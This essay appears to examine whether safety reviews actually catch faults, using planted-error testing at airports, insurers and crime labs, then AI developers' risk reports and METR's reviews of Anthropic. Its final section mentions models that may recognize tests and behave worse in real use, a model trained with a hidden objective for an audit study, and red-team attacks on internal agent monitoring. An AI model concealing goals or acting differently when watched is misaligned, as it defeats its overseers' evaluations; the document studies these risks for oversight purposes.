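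A company may also keep a procedure because courts and regulators have come to expect it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law governs help to determine what it requires. Her main example was American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left much unclear about how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures as protection against lawsuits, and employers adopted them. As these became common, judges increasingly accepted them as signs of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked. That gave other employers a reason to copy them.

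Complaint procedures can help people, which is consistent with Edelman's argument, and a court has good reason to credit an employer whose procedure helps. But if a court gives the same credit to any employer that has a procedure, employers have less reason to find out whether theirs works.

Construction companies seem to take the early steps of this process. A subcontractor in the Take 5 trial said that the cards met no specific legal requirement but would help him show a court that he had been careful. In Australia, a union representative told Lim and colleagues that the construction rules required written method statements only for high-risk work, yet companies wrote them even for walking from the parking lot to the gate. But officials do not always accept such documents. Havinga and colleagues cite a report on a 2013 mining death in Colorado that criticized managers for relying on workers'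 safety cards to identify hazards when the rules required inspections by competent people. Laws that mandate human review of automated decisions could start the same process if regulators accept approval logs as proof of oversight.

### Who profits from checking

Some people earn their living from reviews. A vendor of review software has little to gain from showing that customers could do without it, and an auditor who recommends nothing may find it hard to justify the fee. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that four or five outside auditors examined its safety system each year and disagreed about what should be in it, so the company kept rewriting it. The clients who demanded these audits did none of the rewriting. A union representative accused safety departments of producing procedures to justify their own existence. That is an opponent's view, but a department whose budget depends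 on its workload does have a reason to keep the work.

The people who pay for a review may also want a particular answer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rating agency Moody's used a computer model to help judge the risk of securities backed by bundles of home loans. An analyst made a recommendation to a committee, which set the rating. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency.

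Omid Omidvar, Vern Glaser and Mehdi Safavi studied Moody's mortgage model using a government inquiry's report and interviews under oath. They use the term "algorithmic inertia" for when an organization relies on a model to respond to changing conditions but fails to keep it up to date. After Moody's introduced the model in 2000, lenders began to approve riskier loans with less paperwork, and borrowers found ways to inflate their credit scores, on which the model relied heavily. When Moody's added a version for subprime loans (those made to riskier borrowers) in 2006, it estimated losses on these loans by extending figures from safer ones. By 2008 Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating.

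Moody's had people checking the model's results throughout. Committee members used their own rules to adjust outputs that looked wrong, but few people understood how the model worked, and the specialists who built it were remote from the people who used it. A senior manager who sat on another high-level committee said it never discussed falling lending standards, which he called "the elephant sitting on the table". Reviewing one security at a time could not correct an assumption that affected all of them, and the regular meetings may have made the model seem better supervised than it was.

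Omidvar and colleagues recommend writing down a model's assumptions, revisiting them regularly, and appointing someone who understands both the model and its use. These steps would have helped if Moody's had merely overlooked the changes, but its chief credit officer said the company tuned the model to be "more efficient, more profitable, cheaper, and more versatile". The account notes that greater accuracy was not among the aims. A company that profits from generous ratings might document a bad assumption and keep it. Moody's executives also had a reason to describe a profitable choice as an oversight, so inertia may explain less of this failure than the account suggests.

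### When it is right to keep a safeguard

Caution about removing safeguards is often sensible, and not just for the manager who would approve the removal. Lim and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the effects of removing many of the practices people call clutter. A safeguard against rare disasters also looks useless most of the time. If a disaster threatens in 2% of years, there is an 82% chance that a perfect safeguard will have nothing to stop in ten years, so a decade without a disaster is almost no evidence of whether the safeguard works.

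A rare disaster can also justify a weak safeguard. Suppose a check costs $50,000 a year and guards against an error that would occur in 2% of years and cost $20 million. The check pays for itself if it catches 12.5% of such errors, so a company that thinks its catch rate is between 10% and 50% should probably keep it. But a check that catches none of these errors saves nothing, so the size of the possible loss alone doesn't justify keeping it.

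Provan suggests asking what an activity is supposed to contribute, how the organization knows it does, and whether everyone involved agrees. At one mine, managers told him they knew their pre-task cards worked because people filled them in. He and the managers went through one month's cards, about 8,000, and found two that reported a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and ticked the boxes as usual.

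The broken machine is more revealing than the count of two reports in 8,000 cards, which could mean that the mine was very safe. The machine's card recorded a real hazard, and nobody fixed it. An organization can learn a lot from such ordinary faults without waiting for a disaster. Provan says that routine forklift inspections have missed bald tires, and an inspector who misses those is unlikely to spot a hairline crack in the brakes. Missed ordinary faults are a weaker guide when spotting a rare danger takes different skills or information.

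It also helps to trace how the safeguard is meant to work. A card that a worker fills in at home can't warn him about a hazard he will first encounter at the site. A shutdown valve that has never closed in an emergency may still have a clear purpose, and engineers can test it. Provan's question about agreement is the weakest of the three, since the Take 5 workers largely agreed that the cards helped someone else. Asking people when the check last changed what they did would give better evidence than asking whether they support it.

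Many weak safeguards need to be repaired rather than removed. Raheemy and colleagues distinguish practices that are wasteful because of how people carry them out from practices that rest on a false or outdated assumption. A safety meeting held in a trailer long before work begins may become useful if the crew holds it at the work site. As an example of an outdated practice, Provan describes a company that made drivers file a form with their route and planned breaks. The company kept the form after it began tracking every vehicle live. When Provan asked why, the staff decided they probably didn't need it.

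### How ineffective workflows end

Organized efforts to remove a practice can succeed. *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* covers 46 systematic reviews of efforts to reduce wasteful care, such as needless antibiotics and scans, 15 of which provided evidence that the efforts worked. Most of the reviews concerned treatments and tests rather than checks on other people's work, where fear of blame may be stronger.

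An order from above can end a workflow quickly because the people who fear making that decision no longer have to, but the replacement may be untested, as it was at the drug company. Changing a payment ends a workflow only if the payment was keeping it going, which may not have been true of Medicare's fee for mammography software.

A tested substitute addresses the manager's problem more directly. She can say that she replaced a safeguard with a better one, so *D* is lower, and she has results to show if something goes wrong. Sweden's screening trial provided such evidence for replacing most second readings by radiologists, and Anthropic had an experiment to cite when it made an automated check the default in place of most permission prompts. But the manager is still assuming that the old review needs a replacement. If it caught nothing, the organization may pay for a new review it doesn't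 need.

Public opposition can also force an organization to give up a system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that people considered harmful. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place. Campaigns typically began when someone discovered the system or its harm. Critics then gathered evidence, publicized it and confronted the owner, who repaired the system, dropped it or changed nothing.

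Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, often under public pressure. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to stop it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Courts and agencies could overrule unwilling owners, but this took much longer. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement. Even after dropping a system, most owners did not revisit the decisions it had influenced.

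Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases and relied on public sources, so the 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. Owners may also have had undisclosed financial reasons. The campaigns targeted automated systems, not the reviews around them. In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm cut a disabled person's care hours, and that person asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessment.

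Public pressure is more likely to add human review than to remove it. Someone whose benefits are cut by an automated system can speak to a reporter, while a ceremonial review mostly wastes a few minutes of many people's time. When such a review lets a harmful decision through, the victim will usually blame the system that made the decision and ask for more checking.

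## Testing a review with planted errors

An organization can measure how much a review catches while leaving the review in place. It plants known faults in the ordinary stream of work, without telling the reviewers which outputs are faulty, and counts how many they stop. Because it knows how many faults it planted, it can calculate the catch rate directly. For example, Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into each tester's permission prompts.

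The method tests one review at a time and can produce a result within weeks. It does not show whether the organization would do better without the review. Finding that out requires comparing outcomes.

### How to plant an error

Suppose an insurer's AI system drafts decisions on medical claims, and employees approve or correct the drafts. To test this review, the insurer should plant the kinds of errors it most needs employees to catch. Misspelled names are easy to plant, but catching them doesn't show that reviewers would stop a draft that wrongly refuses to pay for an operation. Past appeals are a good source of realistic errors, although they include few in the customer's favor, since customers rarely appeal those.

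The planted drafts also have to look like the others. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with hidden weapons and fake bombs. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how screeners recognized some of these tests. One screener told the auditors that local officials used the same bag every time. At another airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. Screeners caught more of the hidden items when local staff ran the tests than when teams from headquarters ran the same ones. An insurer would make a similar mistake if all its planted drafts named the same invented clinic.

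TSA's inspection office took more care. It gave testers detailed stories about their trips and told the airport's security director about a test only just before it began. It tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word spreads quickly among screeners.

Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) cites research showing that people are less likely to notice a target that seldom appears. If 1 draft in 1,000 has a serious fault and the insurer plants one in every 20, its reviewers will be unusually alert. To plant 60 at the natural rate, the insurer needs 60,000 drafts, which 40 employees who each handle 75 a day will get through in 20 working days.

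A planted error must not cause harm if a reviewer approves it. The insurer can keep a hidden list of planted drafts, have its software hold back any that reviewers approve, and check every evening that it has recovered them all. Using invented customers limits the damage if the software fails. A reviewer who catches a planted error also needs to be told quickly that it was planted, before she spends an hour phoning a hospital about an invented patient.

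The insurer can also mix in drafts that experts have confirmed are sound and count how many the reviewers wrongly override. It should also record how each missed fault got through. For example, a better detector would not have helped in one test at a veterans' medical building. The metal detector went off when an undercover investigator carried in a knife, but officers did nothing about it, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026).

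A single round of tests measures how well the review catches errors only under the conditions at the time. The insurer would learn more by planting errors on quiet days and during backlogs, and again after each major change to the AI system.

### How much a count can prove

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 60 planted errors. The measured catch rate is 20%, but luck affects which errors they happen to notice. If *n* is the number of planted errors and *ĉ* is the share caught, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

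*( ĉ + z²/2n ± z·√( ĉ(1 − ĉ)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)*

With *z* set to 1.96, the method produces a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time. Here the range is about 12% to 32%. This refutes the claim that the review catches most faults, but it may not settle whether the review is worth keeping. In an earlier example, a reviewer who spoiled 5% of sound outputs had to catch at least 24.5% of faults to do more good than harm, a threshold that lies inside this range. If the share caught stayed at 20%, the company would need about 400 planted errors to bring the top of the range just below that threshold.

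A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If reviewers miss a share *m* of faults, the chance that they catch all 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when *m* is about 4.9%, so reviewers who caught all 60 might still miss about 1 fault in 20. In general, after *n* tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A company that wants to claim a miss rate below 1% therefore needs to plant about 300 errors, and its reviewers must catch them all.

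Both calculations assume that the planted errors are independent and resemble the real ones. Sixty versions of the same billing mistake are closer to one test than to 60 independent ones.

### False weapons in baggage scans

Airports use planted errors on a huge scale. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Missing a projected threat is harmless because it exists only in the image. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the false image, in case it also contains a real weapon.

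Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The airport aimed to add a false threat to 2.9% of bags. It also ran covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoints, which let the researchers check whether screeners' scores on the false images predicted how well they detected real items.

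Screeners who scored higher on the projected images were also more likely to catch real items in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, but a larger share of the false images. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners had judged about a third of such images unrealistic. An airport can therefore use the scores to compare screeners, or one year with another, but a screener who catches 90% of the false images probably catches a smaller share of real weapons.

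Reliable scores also need a lot of data. At first, about 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Researchers generally want at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job. By the last six months of the study, reaching 0.8 took 324 projections, and 82% of the screeners had not seen that many. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold, so some airports may be giving it to screeners who were just unlucky.

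Reliability fell because scores rose. As the average approached 90%, good screeners had less room to stand out. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images, and Buser and colleagues could not tell which. The airport said it replaced at least a tenth of the images every year, but the rest could have stayed in use. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images first. They also had no usable figures for false alarms, because the system counted the bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke the rules on liquids or electronics.

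### Covert tests and what officials did with them

In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, John Roth, sent auditors with no special training through checkpoints at eight airports to test the whole system, including the equipment and the procedures. The results are classified, but according to a leak reported by Government Executive (2015), screeners missed 95% of the prohibited items. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, told Congress that the results were consistent at every airport and that the auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". TSA's own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

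The department called in TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results. By June 2016, TSA had drawn up 22 corrective actions and changed its leadership, training and policies. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) was satisfied with this response, although 21 of 22 recommendations were still open. The inspector general repeated the tests in 2017, and a source told ABC News that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80% (Fortune, 2017). If both leaks were accurate, screeners' catch rate rose from about 5% to about 20%, but the second round may have been easier.

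TSA took longer to fix the weaknesses than to find them. In 2015 it set up a process to deal with vulnerabilities that affected the whole agency, and its inspection office submitted nine found through covert tests. GAO found that TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018 and had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. Meanwhile, TSA was reporting the flattering results of airport-run tests to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. In July 2018 TSA began moving all covert testing to the inspection office.

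Guards at federal office buildings have a similar record. For GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), investigators tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 buildings, and guards caught them in 14 of 27 attempts. In 488 of the protective service's own tests from 2020 to 2023, guards also caught about half of the items. Over the same four years, guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items. If they caught half of everything, visitors carried in about 750,000 more. The true number may be lower, because most visitors don't hide prohibited items as carefully as testers do.

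The protective service did little to learn from these tests. In more than 80% of cases, its database listed the cause of failure as "human factor", even when the written account pointed to faulty equipment or to guards who had found the item but not notified anyone. Government Executive (2025) reported that the House of Representatives voted 402–0 that year for a bill requiring a standard process for analyzing such tests and corrective training for guards who fail them. Better analysis would help, but training guards would not fix failures caused by broken scanners.

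The worst results come from medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2025, GAO investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 of them without being stopped. By the 3/*n* rule, the true catch rate could be as high as 10%. But this was a poor test of the guards' vigilance, because only two of the buildings had metal detectors, and one of those was not in use. The department had already identified these weaknesses in its own risk assessments.

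Covert tests measure what a checkpoint catches but not what it deters. After US airports began screening every passenger and bag in January 1973, hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to 2 in 1973. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), aviation security expert Jeffrey Price says that even the primitive screening of that time deterred attackers, though it was not the only cause of the drop. He also warns against judging today's checkpoints by old tests. Both points are fair, but an agency should still retest its checkpoints. TSA still defends its record by citing the thousands of prohibited items it finds each year, but that count doesn't measure its catch rate any more than the 750,000 items measure the building guards'.

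### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories have to test their examiners every year to stay accredited, but the examiners usually know when they are taking a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center began adding blind tests in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff first studied the way real evidence arrived in each section, so that the false cases would match it. The quality division then prepared samples for which it knew the correct results. The program eventually covered six sections, including toxicology, fingerprints and firearms.

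Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 blind cases that led to 570 determinations, none of which the laboratory judged unsatisfactory. Applying the 3/*n* rule to the determinations puts the highest plausible error rate at about 0.5%. But determinations from the same case are not independent, because they share the same evidence and often the same examiner. If the rule is applied to the 51 cases instead, the share of cases with an error could be almost 6%.

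The examiners also answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Some of the evidence was in poor condition, so "inconclusive" may often have been the right response. But a laboratory would look almost perfect if it reported only its errors, and terrible if it counted every inconclusive answer as a failure. Anyone testing a review needs to decide beforehand how to score a reviewer who passes a doubtful case to a colleague. She has neither approved the fault nor stopped it, so the test should follow the case until somebody decides.

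### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two reviewers can also estimate how many real faults they have missed, without planting any. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two people separately check the same batch of outputs. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that she finds about half of all faults. Since she found 15, the batch probably contains about 30. In general, the estimate is:

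*N = n₁·n₂ / m*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of faults each reviewer found, and *m* is the number both found. The two reviewers found 25 different faults between them, so about 5 remain. With counts this small, the total could plausibly be as high as 40.

The estimate depends on the reviewers working independently. If the second reviewer in the example had seen the first reviewer's list, she might have confirmed 19 of the 20 faults and added 1 of her own. The formula would then give a total of about 21 faults, all of them already found. In December 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that its second firearms examiners would no longer know what the first had concluded.

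Reviewers can also miss the same faults without speaking to each other. Suppose the batch contains another 20 faults that only a hospital's records would reveal, and neither reviewer can open those records. Their lists do not change, so the estimate is still 30, but the batch contains 50 faults and they have missed 25. Anthropic's permission experiment is a real example in which the company knew the true total. Based on what the testers and the automated check caught, the formula would give an estimate of 35 dangerous commands missed by both, but the actual number was 110.

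Capture–recapture can overestimate how many faults remain when reviewers specialize, because a lawyer and a doctor who check the same letters may find few of the same faults. The method works best with reviewers who have similar skills but different sources of information. When reviewers are likely to miss the same faults, its result is safer to treat as a minimum.

### Cheaper signs

Planting errors takes work, and most organizations already have other evidence about their reviews. The table lists five signs that cost less.

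| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Very short times rule out a proper reading | Whether a long review involved any checking | Leave the file open |
| Reasons given | Whether reviewers mention facts specific to the case | Whether those facts led to the decision | Paste stock sentences or have a chatbot write them |
| Overrides that later prove right | Reviewers know something the system does not | How many faults they missed | Override only the most obvious mistakes |
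| Agreement between independent reviewers | Low agreement means the result depends on who reviews | Whether the reviewers are right | Confer, or approve everything |
| Changes to the system after a catch | Someone acts on what reviewers find | The catch rate | Log trivial fixes |

The time reviewers spend on each file is most useful as evidence that a review isn't working. If a claim file runs to 30 pages and the median approval takes eight seconds, it's clear without planting errors that the reviewers aren't reading it. But requiring them to spend two minutes per file wouldn't ensure that they read it, because they could just leave the file open.

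Written reasons are more informative when a manager checks a sample of them against the files. The protective service's "human factor" entries, for example, seem to explain what happened only if nobody compares them with the events.

Successful overrides can make a reviewer look better at catching faults than she is. If 9 of her 10 overrides prove right, she has good judgment about the cases she changes, but if the stream contained 100 faults, she caught only 9% of them. Selective labels, where outcomes are observed only for some decisions, can also hide whether an override was right.

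High agreement between reviewers can be worthless when most outputs are sound. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree on 90.5% of them. An organization should instead measure how many of the outputs rejected by at least one reviewer were rejected by both. In this example, it would be only about 1 in 39.

Upstream changes are the hardest of these signs to fake, because someone has to alter the software, data or instructions, and the fault should then become rarer. The mine worker's two cards about a broken machine, by contrast, led to no repair. But a review that leads to one important repair a year may still miss nearly everything else, so these signs are better for choosing which reviews to test first than for judging whether a review works.

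### Objections to planting errors

Reviewers who expect planted errors may look harder, so the test could overstate how well they normally work. Airports see this as an advantage, since having false threats to find keeps screeners alert. A company gets the same benefit only while it continues to plant errors. If it tests for a month, announces a good result and stops, the reviewers may go back to approving items without checking them. Planting a few errors all year round avoids this problem because reviewers then always work under test conditions. Frequent feedback carries a risk, however. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that no false threat was present.

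Employees may also feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The insurer can reduce this resentment by announcing that it will plant errors, but not when. Screeners at the European airport likewise knew that false images were used to measure their performance. The insurer can also promise to use the results to judge the review rather than individual reviewers. An employee who catches 3 of 5 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%, so disciplining her for that score would be unfair. A manager could still break the promise, and some airports do reward or penalize screeners for their scores.

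A company can't plant a kind of fault it has never thought of, so a high catch rate applies only to the kinds of faults in the test. The people who choose those faults may have the same blind spots as the people who built the system. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 described 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers. Of the 30 scenarios its operations office planned to test the following year, only one used those lanes, because officials relied mostly on their own judgment in choosing what to test. An organization can ask outsiders to design some of the faults, and the next round of tests can include every serious mistake that got past reviewers. Experts who recheck a random sample of approved outputs may also notice new kinds of faults. These steps don't guarantee that reviewers will catch a fault nobody has imagined, but a review that misses familiar faults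 gives little reason to expect that it will catch unfamiliar ones.

The tests can become a ritual too. In 2008, seven years before the leaked results caused an uproar, GAO reported that TSA could make fuller use of its covert tests. An agency can send out testers, file their reports, record a vague cause for each failure and carry on as before, while citing the tests as proof that it takes security seriously. An organization can make this less likely by deciding in advance how it will respond to a bad result. The insurer might commit to adding an automatic check within three months if reviewers catch fewer than 30 of 60 planted errors, and ask someone outside the claims department to confirm that it has done so. Running the test has little point if managers won't name any result that would lead them to change the review.

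## Telling real from ceremonial safety review at AI developers

An insurer can plant 60 false drafts among 60,000 and count how many its employees catch. A company about to release an AI model can't test its review this way, because it is making a single decision and has no models known to be catastrophic to mix in with its ordinary ones.

Developers usually review a model as a whole before they release it, and sometimes again afterward. They test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for misalignment, a tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Many publish a safety framework, which sets out the precautions they will take at each level of danger. Some also write a risk report or a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about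 misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company has considered the right threats.

### Why whole models are harder to review

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, 1 in 50 is dangerous, and reviewers wrongly clear half of the dangerous ones. A dangerous model will get through about once every ten years. By then the company will have replaced its tests, its models and probably most of its reviewers, so it can't wait for failures to learn how often its reviewers catch dangerous models. Waiting would also be too dangerous if a failure could be catastrophic.

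Earlier models are also an uncertain guide to new ones. Anthropic concedes in its report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A gun in a suitcase looks the same whether or not somebody is testing the screener, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well in it and worse in real use.

The developer reviews its own product. It chooses the tests, interprets the results, writes the standard and earns the revenue if the model passes. Its conflict of interest is greater than that of Moody's, which depended on the banks whose securities it rated but had not created those securities.

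### Probative value

An activity has probative value if it can change what people believe about a danger. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity gives people more confidence than its findings justify. They took their examples from past accidents, where hindsight makes bad reasoning easy to spot, so the paper describes the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

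A little probability makes the idea precise. Let *d* be the chance, before the review, that a model is dangerous. Let *u* be the chance that the review clears a dangerous model and *w* the chance that it clears a safe one. Once the review has cleared the model, the chance that it is dangerous is:

*d·u / (d·u + (1 − d)·w)*

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before review, and the review clears 95% of safe models. If it also clears 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 9.5%. If it clears just 20% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.3%. The two reviews might produce reports of equal length with the same conclusion. If a review clears dangerous models as often as safe ones, the chance stays at 10% and the result provides no evidence either way.

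In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and his 2009 *Nimrod Review* found that the design had been dangerous for decades.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, which was the best opportunity to find such flaws. But according to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading the reports.

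Thirty years of flying provided real evidence about common faults, but much less about a rare fire. People who write a safety case believing that the aircraft is safe will write much the same document whether it is safe or dangerous, so *u* in the formula is close to *w*.

### What to ask about a safety review

A review can provide evidence about a model's safety only if the model can fail it. An outsider can therefore ask whether the company named, before testing, a result that would stop or delay the release. Without such a rule, managers can explain away each worrying finding as it arrives. Some companies build such a rule into their software. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes pipelines that automatically block a model if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origins. Its review of 44 studies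 of such mechanisms found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them in realistic conditions.

Even a threshold set in advance constrains a company only as long as the company leaves it in place. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. An update can be an improvement, but if a company changes a threshold after seeing the result, it has not really set that threshold in advance.

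If a review at the company has ever stopped, delayed or restricted a release, its reviews can have that effect. Having no such case is weaker evidence that reviews are ceremonial, because a company with few releases may never have built a model that deserved to be stopped. Smaller effects count too, such as a safeguard that engineers added because of a finding.

Reviewers also need the raw evidence and the freedom to publish their disagreement. Someone who reads only the company's summary can check whether the argument is consistent, but not whether the company left out an awkward result. If a reviewer with the raw evidence finds such a result but can't disclose it, the public won't learn about it from her.

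The most demanding question about a safety review is whether anyone has tested its method on a known danger, much as planted errors test reviewers of single outputs. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a whole model. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. One planted flaw is a small test, but it shows how much a reviewer's access can matter.

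Companies can test their monitoring in a similar way. METR's *Updates*, the publication list of a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, describes two such exercises from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and later one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times, which is good evidence that the tests were real.

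The executive who makes the final decision may overrule the reviewers, sometimes with good reason, since reviewers' own overrides can be wrong. But she should record her decision and reasons so that the board or a later investigator can tell whether the reviewers missed a danger or she dismissed their warning.

If a company can do only one part of safety review well, it should test whether its review method detects dangerous models. Reviewers with full authority will still approve a dangerous model in good faith if their test can't detect the danger, while reviewers with a sensitive test will leave a warning on record even if they have no authority.

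### What METR's agreement was worth

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews are detailed enough for the questions to be applied to them. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

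METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but this agreement gives little support to Anthropic's methods. If a method would probably report low risk whether or not the risk was low, then *u* is close to *w*, and METR must have had other grounds for its belief. Those grounds were mostly the limits of what the models could do, and they provide less reassurance each time a developer makes the models more capable.

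The October review has mixed results on the other questions. It appeared about three months after the date it covered, so it could not have delayed those models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples omitted from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, so in this case the veto right did not protect the company from sharp criticism.

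METR's earlier reviews show another weakness. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It doubted that Anthropic's tests for misalignment were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognize them, and noted that they had missed some minor misbehavior. METR said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

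Uneventful weeks after a release are weak evidence about rare disasters, just as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying were. They also come too late to inform the most important decision, which is whether to release.

The same thing happened with the risk that AI might automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion that its model could not yet do this mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests. The report alone therefore did not justify its conclusion when Anthropic wrote it.

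METR's tests also have limits. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

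### What deeper access revealed

In November METR published two reports based on much more access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Comparing the public and private versions of the August report helps explain why access matters. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator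 implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but a reader would probably not have guessed how close the estimate was to 2.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, particularly when the danger under review is accelerating AI development. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know what is missing but cannot judge it for themselves.

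*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

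METR has reached the same main conclusion as Anthropic in each of these reviews and in its first, which METR (2025) published after both sides had revised their drafts. Like an approval rate, this record could mean either that the company was right each time or that its reviewers were too close to it. The criticism in the reviews counts against the second explanation, because a captured reviewer would have little reason to say that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Gyges is right about authority, though, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release.

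### Evaluators inside the companies

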